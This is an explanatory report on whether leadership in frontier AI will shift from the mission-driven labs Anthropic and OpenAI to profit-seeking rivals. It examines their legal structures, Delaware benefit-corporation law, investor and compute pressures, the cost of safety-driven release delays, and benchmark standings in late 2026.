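# Will the lead in AI pass from mission-driven labs to profit-seeking companies, and what would that mean for safety?

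## What is a mission-driven AI lab, and how could it lose the lead to ordinary companies?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, and only a few companies can build them. Training and running them takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Compute costs so much that it limits how a developer can organise itself. Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, had raised about $141 billion by October 2026 and taken on roughly $800 billion in compute commitments, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the company's filing for its share sale.

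Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lead the field in late 2026. Both are mission-driven labs, meaning that a charter or governing body legally commits them to a public purpose besides profit. Most of their rivals are ordinary companies, with no legal purpose beyond the interests of their shareholders. Many observers expect the lead to pass to those rivals, or the two labs to become ordinary companies themselves. Either change matters for safety because the labs' founders chose unusual structures so that somebody could put the mission ahead of revenue when they conflict. How much would be lost without those structures depends on what they require people to do.

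### The legal forms

A nonprofit has no owners. It can earn money, but it must spend the proceeds on its stated purpose, and its directors owe their duties to that purpose and to the public it serves. State attorneys general supervise American charities and can sue to protect their assets. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. Its founding announcement, quoted in *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025), promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". But a nonprofit cannot sell shares, so donors or lenders have to pay for the chips.

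In 2019 OpenAI created a capped-profit subsidiary, a company that limits how much each investor can get back. Feldman and colleagues give the cap as 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. Any value above the caps would go to the nonprofit parent. Very few companies ever succeed enough to reach a cap that high, and one newspaper critic thought the cap might as well not exist. OpenAI gave up the capped-profit structure when it restructured in October 2025.

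Both labs now use the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public benefit. A PBC can sell shares, pay dividends and list on a stock exchange like any other company. PBC status doesn't determine who chooses the directors, and each lab has added a second layer of governance for that choice.

At Anthropic that layer is a purpose trust, which exists to serve an aim instead of named beneficiaries. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body of trustees with no financial stake, who elect a majority of the directors through a special class of stock that carries no right to profits. At OpenAI a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has this role. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the Foundation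 alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them, through its Class N shares. Bracy points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and still control the board. Microsoft owns slightly more of OpenAI, about 27%, but appoints no directors.

An ordinary corporation has neither layer. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) sets out the standard for ordinary corporations in Delaware, whose law governs both labs' operating companies. Directors must try to maximise long-term value for stockholders, and they may consider everyone else "only instrumentally to advance that end". A board can still spend heavily on preventing accidents if it judges that an accident would cost stockholders more, but it cannot openly accept a permanent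 loss to stockholders for the sake of the public.

Founders control some ordinary corporations through shares with extra votes. At SpaceX, the rocket company that absorbed Elon Musk's AI developer xAI in February 2026, Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put Musk's voting power after the company's listing at about 82.4%. Alphabet, the parent of Google, also has ten-vote shares. A shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* put Larry Page and Sergey Brin at 52% of the votes with less than 11% of the stock, and both men were among the ten directors up for election in Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). A founder in this position can ignore impatient investors, and so could in principle give up profit for safety, but nobody can make him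 do so or stop him from putting profit first.

Anthropic has borrowed from this model too. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company's stock comes in five classes, only one of which the public can buy. One special share gives the founders 50.1% of the general shareholder vote.

### What Delaware law requires of a PBC

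The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC's board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit named in the company's charter. The statute doesn't specify how much weight each should get, so a board that gives the public benefit a great deal of weight complies, and one that gives it little very probably does too.

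Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance. Together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company trades on a national exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of stock. OpenAI's *Our structure* valued the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion and a 2% stake about $10 billion. While OpenAI remains private, then, only its very large investors, or a large group of smaller ones, could bring a case. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so $2 million worth is now enough to sue. Many people regard a stock-market listing as a threat to a company's mission, but it makes this kind of lawsuit easier to bring.

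Such a suit would be hard to win. The statute deems directors to have met their duties to the stockholders and the company if their decision was informed and disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself make a director an interested party. A company can also shield its directors from paying damages for failing to balance competing interests, because that failure does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless there is a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. Directors also owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries under the statute. A member of the public harmed by a reckless release might have other legal claims, but not a claim that the directors neglected the mission.

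Stockholders would also have trouble finding out that something had gone wrong. A PBC must report to them on its public benefit at least once every two years, but its board chooses the objectives and how to measure progress toward them. The company doesn't have to publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require it to.

Delaware introduced the PBC in 2013, but no court ruled directly on what PBC directors owe until *Drakes Landing*, decided on 29 July 2026. The case concerned MPower Financing, a private PBC short of cash. A committee of independent directors approved a rescue by two existing lenders that would raise their combined holding from about 25% of the stock to nearly 85%, and other stockholders sued. Directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation must seek the best price reasonably available for the stockholders. The court held that this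 duty does not apply to PBC directors, who must balance all three interests even when they sell control. It dismissed the suit under the statutory safe harbour.

Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, conclude from the ruling that a disinterested and informed board with a rational purpose has considerable protection and flexibility. That seems right. It gives a board a good defence against investors angry that it turned down money for the sake of safety, and much the same defence against anyone who thinks it betrayed the mission by taking the money. The plaintiffs in this first case were investors who complained about the search for a better deal and made no argument about the public benefit, which is telling because most people with standing to sue over a mission bought their shares to make money.

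Enforcement can be stronger than this. Nevada lets its attorney general sue a benefit corporation that drifts from its purpose, while Delaware does not, according to a July 2025 comparison of AI developers by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. California's attorney general watches OpenAI because a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. OpenAI's memorandum with the state requires the Foundation to give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or the loss of its power to appoint directors. The memorandum also goes beyond the Delaware balance by requiring OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions.

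### The developers compared

The Future of Life Institute classed Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai) as ordinary for-profit companies. SpaceX, the French developer Mistral and the Chinese e-commerce group Alibaba also belong in this group.

| Developer | Legal form | Who controls the board | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delaware PBC with a purpose trust; listed | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority (four of seven seats); the founders' special share decides the rest | Responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit (in charter) |
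| OpenAI | Delaware PBC under a nonprofit; private | The OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes all directors | Ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity (in charter) |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Google, whose parent Alphabet is an ordinary listed corporation | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half of Alphabet's votes | Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity (slogan) |
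| Meta | Ordinary listed corporation | Mark Zuckerberg, with a majority of votes | Build the future of human connection (slogan) |
| SpaceX (includes xAI) | Ordinary listed corporation, Texas | Elon Musk, with about 82% of votes at listing | Make life multiplanetary and understand the universe (prospectus) |
| Mistral | Ordinary private company, France | Founders and private investors | Make frontier AI available to everyone (slogan) |
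| DeepSeek | Ordinary private company, China | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng | Unravel the mystery of artificial general intelligence (slogan) |
| Alibaba | Ordinary listed company | A partnership of senior managers, which may nominate a majority | Make it easy to do business anywhere (slogan) |
| Z.ai | Ordinary listed company, China | Shareholders, by general vote | Make machines think like humans (slogan) |

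A company's stated purpose alone is a poor guide to whether it is mission-driven. Google DeepMind's slogan could be mistaken for OpenAI's mission, and SpaceX's prospectus includes the aim to "extend the light of consciousness to the stars", according to Fortune's *SpaceX finally files IPO prospectus* (2026). Only Anthropic and OpenAI have directors who are legally required to take the company's purpose into account.

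Even so, the two labs differ from the other seven only in degree. Both sell products, compete for customers and want their investors to do well. Anthropic has gone public, and *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI was considering a 2027 listing when it added two bank CEOs to its boards. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as an attempt to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

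The two labs also differ from each other. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), the law professors Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg call Anthropic a "socially oriented" company, which exists mainly to pursue its mission under a trust that takes no profits. They argue that OpenAI has become an "income-generating" company, which runs a competitive business whose surplus can pay for its parent's charity, much as a drug maker and a brewer fund the Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg foundations. On this view, OpenAI's board can present almost any lucrative contract as good for the mission, because the money funds good works.

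The sums involved give the argument some force. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reported that the Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and that it gave away about $41 million that year. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) adds that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. But Eldar and Ørberg don't discuss the clause that bars OpenAI's directors from weighing profit on safety questions. On paper, that clause is stricter than the three-way balance required of Anthropic. Its effect in practice depends on which decisions the directors agree to treat as safety questions.

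### Three routes

The lead could pass to ordinary companies in three ways, and each would leave different evidence.

Ordinary companies could overtake the mission-driven labs by building better models, even if the labs' structures stay intact. The sign would be Google, Meta, SpaceX or a Chinese developer topping capability tests for several releases in a row, then gaining customers and revenue.

In a conversion, a mission-driven lab adopts a more ordinary legal structure. Legal documents would record the change, whether it was an amended charter, a merger, or a trust or foundation giving up its special shares. Conversion is possible at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation's own board decides whether to surrender its special shares, called Class N stock. At Anthropic, according to Eldar and Ørberg, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can amend the trust and its powers,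 and Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Under erosion, the structure still formally exists but no longer changes decisions. The evidence would be a series of hard choices, such as whether to release a risky model before a competitor does, in which the overseers could have stepped in but the company each time did what an ordinary company would have done. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) points out this gap between holding a right and using it. At OpenAI, the chief executive or his delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but a committee of the Foundation can halt the release. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for Anthropic to refer such decisions to its board.

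Erosion is by far the hardest of the three to prove. Companies disclose little about how their boards work. An overseer who never intervenes may be powerless or may agree with the managers, or the managers may drop bad plans before anyone has to object.

The routes can also reinforce one another. A lab that fears falling behind needs money for compute, and investors can ask it to change its corporate structure in return. Investors did so in OpenAI's 2024 funding round. According to Feldman and colleagues, their money would turn into debt unless the company restructured as a for-profit business within two years.

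## Who expects the shift, and what reasons do they give?

Most people who predict the shift give a financial reason. Frontier models cost more to build than any charity can pay, so the labs depend on investors and chip suppliers, and the forecasters expect those backers to get their way eventually. Some expect the careful labs to fall behind, while others expect them to keep the lead but stop being careful.

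### The forecasts

David Sacks is a venture capitalist who later advised the Trump administration on AI. In June 2024, on the *All-In* podcast, which he co-hosts, he argued that companies that care more about safety will lose to those that care less. The usual argument for this view is that safety work takes time, staff and compute, so a company that does less of it can release better models sooner and win customers.

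A month later, *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (2024) reached a different conclusion. The essay ran in Dominik Hermle's newsletter and on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its members have put a great deal of money and talent into AI safety. The essay's first thesis is that only profit-maximizers stay at the frontier. It argues that investors and compute providers have so much leverage, and so much spending to justify, that even a lab run by people who care mainly about safety must act as if its goal were to maximize profit. It therefore advises safety advocates to expect little from corporate structures and voluntary safety policies, and to put their hopes in legislation.

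The essay mainly predicts erosion, but it allows for the other two routes. Executives and large investors can change a structure that gets in their way, and if a lab resists, its backers can fund a competitor that doesn't. The forecast is so broad that almost the only clear evidence against it would be a lab that gave up a lot of money for safety and still stayed at the frontier.

In *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left*, the technology investor Michael Dempsey (2026) argued that the safety movement had roughly twelve months to build its aims into technical and social infrastructure, after which stock listings and competition would make this "permanently impossible". He was writing in early 2026, just after Anthropic had clashed with the Pentagon over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. He too expected erosion, arguing that once the labs answered to public shareholders, any safety measure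 that depended on executives' goodwill or voluntary promises would last only a few quarters.

Dempsey's deadline rests on his guess that OpenAI and Anthropic would both list within six to eighteen months. He was right about Anthropic, which listed that November. But the deadline also depends on how fast public shareholders change what a company does, and he offers no evidence on that. A founder with control of the general vote could resist shareholders for years, or a company could start trying to please investors long before it lists.

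The *Financial Times* columnist Robert Armstrong makes the same prediction without a deadline. In an April 2026 column, which Delfineo's *AI companies are just companies* (2026) summarises, he argues that AI firms will maximise shareholders' returns as far as the law allows, like every other corporation, and will choose profit whenever it conflicts with principle. This is wrong as a description of the law for Anthropic and OpenAI, whose directors may give up profit for a public benefit, but Armstrong could still be right about what the companies will do.

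If Sacks is right, Anthropic and OpenAI should be losing ground. They still lead in late 2026, which counts against him so far. Dempsey, Armstrong and the Forum essay predict that the labs will keep winning by behaving like their competitors, so the labs' lead doesn't count against that view.

### The argument from capital

All of these forecasts draw on an argument about who pays for compute, but only the Forum essay sets it out in full. The argument starts with how much compute costs. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Serving its customers cost another $2.4 billion. Its revenue in those six months was $16.28 billion, so research computing alone took about 60% of revenue.

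Even a company with that much revenue has trouble funding itself, because it must order computing capacity years before it knows what the capacity will earn. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) recounts how Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the problem at a conference in December 2025. If the company orders too little, it loses customers to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may not have the revenue to pay. The labs therefore sell shares to investors, who take on that risk. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, including $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised, and the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix joined the round.

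This matters for safety because people who supply money or chips on this scale can ask for something in return, and can take their business elsewhere if they don't get it. The Forum essay argues that Microsoft would be imprudent to fund a lab if it had good reason to think the lab might refuse, on altruistic grounds, to release a model on which Microsoft had spent billions, since another lab, or a team inside Microsoft, would release it. Investors don't need to say this, because a lab that wants to raise money next year knows it has to look like a good investment.

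OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 shows how quickly backers can offer a lab's employees an alternative. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, recall that when the nonprofit board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board had the legal power to fire him, but it reversed itself because Microsoft had plenty of compute and was ready to hire almost everyone who worked there.

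Fried and Reiter, both at Harvard Law School, raise a risk to investors that the other writers overlook. Most critics fear that a lab's mission guardians, the directors or trustees who can override investors, will do too little. Fried and Reiter think the guardians may also do too much, and wreck the company along with its mission. They cite the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose parent, Unilever, had agreed to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Counter-boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions in market value. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream in perpetuity, the opposite of what the directors had wanted.

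If Fried and Reiter are right, guardians who use their powers against the owners' interests give the owners a reason to take those powers away. Allowing gradual erosion could then be a guardian's best strategy for keeping the job. There are only two cases, though, and in both the guardians acted suddenly and in public, while a guardian who quietly talked a company out of something would probably go unnoticed.

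Some of the suppliers with leverage over Anthropic also compete with it. Google rents computing capacity to Anthropic, owns part of the company, and sells rival models. Microsoft does all three and also owns more than a quarter of OpenAI. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, rents Anthropic time on its Colossus clusters. According to an investor page by inter.capital, SpaceX disclosed in May 2026 that the deal is worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and that either side can leave on 90 days' notice. SpaceX could therefore take a large amount of compute away from a competitor within a quarter.

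The argument has two weak points. One is that cloud suppliers also depend on the labs that buy from them. According to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, Anthropic must pay three cloud companies at least $276 billion, even for capacity it never uses: $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. With that much in future sales at stake, Google has little interest in ruining Anthropic over a delayed model.

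The other is the step from "investors want returns" to "the lab must maximise profit". Investors need a return that beats their alternatives, and a lab whose shares are in high demand can offer them less than the maximum. Anthropic seems to have been in that position in November 2026. EconoTimes reported initial terms of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The company sold more shares than that, at $83, to people who knew that its directors could put safety ahead of their returns. A lab with weaker models would have had much less room to bargain. The argument from capital therefore applies most strongly to a mission-driven lab that is starting to fall behind, which is also when it would be most tempted to cut corners.

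### What a quarter without growth would cost Anthropic

Anthropic's filings for its share sale give a rough measure of the pressure. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion the quarter before and $1.38 billion a year earlier. The company has $70.7 billion of commitments due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) takes the same figure from the final prospectus. If sales stopped growing, revenue over those twelve months would be $67.8 billion, about $2.9 billion less than the commitments, even before salaries.

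Sales are still growing. They rose by 47% between the second quarter and the third, and by about 144% in the quarter before that. Suppose Anthropic holds back a new model for three months because of a safety problem, and sales stay flat for that quarter and then grow again at the old rate. Let *R* be the latest quarterly revenue and *g* the quarterly growth factor, which is 1.47 if sales grow by 47%. The next four quarters would bring in *R*(*g* + *g*² + *g*³ + *g*⁴) without the delay and *R*(1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³) with it, so the delay costs *R*(*g*⁴ − 1) over the year.

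| Quarterly growth | Revenue over four quarters, no delay | Revenue with one flat quarter | Lost in the flat quarter | Lost over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | $193.6 billion | $131.9 billion | $7.9 billion | $61.7 billion |
| 20% | $109.2 billion | $91.0 billion | $3.4 billion | $18.2 billion |
| 10% | $86.6 billion | $78.7 billion | $1.7 billion | $7.9 billion |

The first row is closer to an upper bound than a forecast. Growth of 47% a quarter would more than quadruple revenue in a year, and Anthropic expects its growth rate to decline. The true cost could also be lower than estimated because a delayed model would probably not stop growth, as the company would keep signing up customers for its existing models. The cost would be higher if customers left for a competitor during the wait and stayed there.

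Even at a growth rate of 20%, a single three-month delay costs about $18 billion over the year, nearly twice what Anthropic spent on research computing in the first half of 2026. But on these assumptions, revenue still exceeds the year's commitments of $70.7 billion in every row of the table, including the rows with a flat quarter.

Such a delay is plausible. According to a new risk factor that Rijo quotes from the amended filing, Anthropic "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Meeting it would bring additional safety rules into force.

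The longer term looks harder. The commitments total $900.9 billion, and EconoTimes reports that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of this before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. If the $451.6 billion includes the first year's $70.7 billion, the 39 months after that year will cost about $117 billion a year, or 1.7 times what the company earns at its latest quarterly rate. If the first year is not included, those months will cost more. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," the company wrote, as quoted by Kahn. A lab that has signed such contracts can slow down for a while, but it must become much larger to survive.

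Anthropic's customers have made no comparable promises. About 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that in June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver. But customers have shown no wish to leave so far. Rijo gives the company's net revenue retention as about 900%, which means existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier.

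Some of the commitments are also less binding than the total suggests. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that an earlier filing gave a slightly lower total, of which $213.8 billion came with conditions or rights to terminate. Amodei has said that the company plans its purchases around a scenario near the 10th percentile, where growth is worse than in about nine out of ten of the futures it considers. If so, Anthropic has left itself some room to absorb bad luck, and it could use that room to absorb a delay for safety instead.

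Anthropic also has new cash from its share offering. On 20 November 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering had closed with gross proceeds of $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold. The sale had raised a record $81.3 billion before the underwriters bought extra shares, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC bought another $26.0 billion of stock in a private sale at the same price.

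Some of the suppliers' money came from earlier commitments. Zinner explains that Google's purchase of about $10 billion reduced by the same amount the financing Anthropic could request from it later, and that AMD's $2.5 billion counted toward an investment it had already promised. The two deals turned about $12.5 billion of conditional financing into cash. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with equipment and offers it loans to help pay the rent on that equipment, bought about $1 billion.

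After fees, Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales. It already had about $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count from the October filing. Together, that is enough to pay the first year's commitments more than three times over, even with no revenue. For the next year or two, the listing does more to ease pressure from investors than to add to it, because a company with around $250 billion can risk annoying them. How long that lasts depends on how much more compute Anthropic orders. People who worry about the mission, however, tend to treat the listing as the moment when the pressure begins.

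### Rivals with other businesses to pay the bills

Google, Meta and SpaceX can make the same bet with less at stake because each can cover losses on AI with income from other businesses. Google earns its money mostly from advertising on search and video, Meta from advertising on social networks, and SpaceX from rocket launches and satellite internet. They don't need to recover the cost of their models by any particular date, and a disappointing model doesn't threaten the whole company.

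AI developers bill for tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. The best argument that profit-seeking companies will overtake the mission-driven labs is that a company with profits from other businesses could sell tokens below cost for years. Kahn notes that Anthropic warns investors it may have to cut its token prices. Anthropic and OpenAI could match below-cost prices only by spending their investors' money, and Anthropic would also have to keep paying for computing capacity it ordered when token prices were higher. The mission-driven labs could therefore run out of money first, even if they built better models.

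SpaceX fits the argument less well than the other two. It sold $75 billion of shares in its June 2026 listing, a record until Anthropic broke it five months later, so having another business evidently didn't free it from needing outside capital. Google also has reasons to avoid a price war with Anthropic in particular. By Zinner's account, it owned 13.4% of Anthropic's stock after Anthropic's listing, and it would be undercutting one of its own largest cloud customers.

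Outside income could make an ordinary company safer. A firm that earns most of its money elsewhere can delay a model for three months and still pay its bills, while Anthropic has almost nothing else to sell. Dempsey names Google as a possible exception to his forecast. A serious accident with a Google model could damage a brand that billions of people use, and it would help officials who want to break the company up. Dempsey isn't sure whether these risks would lead to real safety research or only to better public relations. Google's wealth lets it either wait or race, and its legal form doesn't require it to do one or the other.

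### Would the market pay for safety?

The forecasters assume that safety costs money and earns none. If customers would pay more for a safer model, or insurers and courts would penalize companies for dangerous ones, a company could invest in safety purely out of self-interest, and it would matter much less who took the lead.

Dempsey thinks safety can last only if it is "priced into the asset", and he wants that done before the opportunity passes. He proposes three ways to do it. The first is certification, so that a business can't deploy an AI system until somebody has checked it. The second is the service-level agreement, a contract in which a supplier promises a certain standard of performance and pays if it falls short. The third is liability for the damage an autonomous system causes when it fails, including losses that no insurer will cover. Each would give the developer a financial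 reason to prevent accidents, even after a change of managers or owners.

Computer security developed in roughly this way. Companies spent little on it until break-ins became expensive, and then a large industry grew up to prevent them. Two AI developers have already responded to legal threats, though only after people had been hurt. When xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people in the winter of 2025–26, the company restricted the feature after California's attorney general opened an investigation. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, announced new safety features after parents sued over the deaths of their children.

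The main evidence against the commercial case comes from Dempsey himself, who says safety has already "lost the market" once. Its advocates bet that users, regulators and investors would prefer careful labs, but he says users revolted against preachy models and the labs that moved fastest won the customers. But users who dislike a chatbot that lectures them may still pay for one that doesn't leak company secrets. Anthropic's heavy reliance on business customers is consistent with companies valuing a trustworthy supplier, but it is equally consistent with Claude being good at writing software.

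Events in the summer of 2026 favour the second explanation. Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes mainly to the quality of its models in practical use. Users disliked several versions of its Opus model and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. He also mentions data retention problems with Fable, Anthropic's leading public model, and a possible summer lull. None of these reasons concerns whether a model might help someone build a weapon. Customers noticed small differences in usefulness within weeks, but they have no comparable signal of which developer tests more carefully.

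Markets reward a developer for protecting its paying customers. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't lose the bank's money, but it has little reason to pay extra for one that is less likely to help a stranger attack a water supply, because the bank would bear little of the harm. Courts and insurers can partly correct this by making the developer pay. However, a company can lose no more than it owns, and insurers price risks from past losses, which a new kind of catastrophe would not yet have produced. The commercial case for safety is therefore good for accidents that are frequent, traceable and small enough to compensate, and weakest for the disasters that led the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic to want unusual governance structures.

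### Researchers, votes and the middle way

A frontier lab needs researchers as well as money. Researchers are scarce, and many of them care about what their work is for. Dempsey observes that Anthropic loses noticeably fewer staff than its competitors, and he attributes this partly to a shared belief in safety. If he is right, better retention offsets some of the mission's cost, and a lab that dropped its mission might lose the people who made the lab worth investing in. He expects this advantage to shrink as AI takes over more of the research.

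However, staff don't always side with the mission. In 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees backed the chief executive against the board that was supposed to protect the mission. Fried and Reiter list employees paid in equity, along with founders and investors, among the people who push guardians toward profit. A stock market listing lets such employees sell their shares at a known price, which may sharpen the conflict. A listing can also drive away a lab's supporters. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that Anthropic, now newly public, is losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it.

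A lab can also try to raise money without handing over control, as Anthropic has largely done. The suppliers that bought $26 billion of its stock received Class N shares, which carry the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no general vote. Amazon and Google, two of its largest outside shareholders, also hold Class N shares. This arrangement counters the simplest version of the argument from capital, in which investors outvote the people who care about safety.

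But votes are only one way to influence a company. According to inter.capital, Amazon agreed in April 2026 to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, with up to $20 billion of that depending on milestones, and Anthropic agreed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years. Zinner points out that suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent, but he adds that these rights don't show that anyone has used them to pressure the company. Investors did keep one emergency power, a supermajority vote that can end Anthropic's trust. Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch" and expect any future lab with guardians to copy it.

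So far Anthropic's investors have complained about how the company is run more than they have tried to control it. The news site The Information interviewed several of them for a profile of Amodei, which 凤凰网 (ifeng) published in Chinese as *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026). One described him as more like a religious leader than a chief executive. Others complained that he ignored experienced advisers even when the company faced serious threats. According to the profile, when Amodei was at OpenAI, his safety team's fears about a model the company had not yet trained delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft for months, though Microsoft did eventually invest. Both stories suggest that investors will tolerate considerable frustration and delay for a share in a leading lab.

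Amodei responds to the forecasts by accepting that the danger is real and describing two ways a lab can fail: "Either you betray your values, or you become irrelevant," a line Afifi-Sabet (2026) used as the title of a short article. He argues for a middle way, in which a lab builds carefully and also succeeds commercially, so that it has the money and standing to influence how everyone else behaves. He therefore accepts most of the argument from capital, agreeing that a lab without commercial success will not stay at the frontier, and disputes only that success requires a lab to betray its values.

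The middle way can justify almost anything that keeps a lab in front, because staying in front is supposed to serve the mission. The Forum essay made this objection in 2024, when Anthropic had just released what were arguably the most advanced models available. Anthropic's filing strengthens the objection. By Mowshowitz's reading, the company's central plan is to have AI do more and more of the research that produces better AI, and the company tells investors in the filing that the business will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Competitors strongly influence what Anthropic thinks it can do without falling behind, whatever its charter permits.

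A lab that follows the middle way should sometimes turn down money that an ordinary company would take, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. According to Dempsey, Anthropic kept its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, and OpenAI got the contract. Anthropic's quarterly revenue then rose from about $4.7 billion at the start of the year to $17 billion by the third quarter, and investors kept buying its shares. This is real evidence against the claim that only profit-maximizers can stay at the frontier. But the contract was worth only about $200 million, and Anthropic could refuse it without holding back a model. Delaying a major release by three months could cost the company ninety times as much, even if its growth slowed to 20% a quarter.

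## Which companies lead frontier AI now?

Anthropic and OpenAI still have the best public models, so the overtaking that Sacks predicted in 2024 has not happened. Google is a close third and briefly held first place in late 2025 and again in early 2026. SpaceX, Meta and the Chinese developers are further behind than they appeared in the summer of 2026.

### The scores in November 2026

Several tests together are a better guide to a model's ability than one, because a developer can tune a model to a well-known test, and a model that writes excellent software may be mediocre at tax returns. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index. Office work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter of the score, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

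The largest part of the coding score comes from FrontierCode 2.0, a set of 132 tasks in real open-source software projects. Graders judge whether the project's maintainer would accept the model's change, and a change that fails any essential check scores zero. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran the test in October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42%. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 28%, the highest among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in the company's own comparison in November.

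ARC-AGI-3, from the nonprofit ARC Prize, tests how well a model handles unfamiliar tasks. It places the model in a game-like environment without stating the goal, so the model has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. A second setup, adapted to each developer's system, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the second.

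GDPx is a test of 206 very hard tasks in fields such as chip design, biology, law and finance, made by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The best model scored 12% when the test came out at the start of November. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported new scores at the end of the month.

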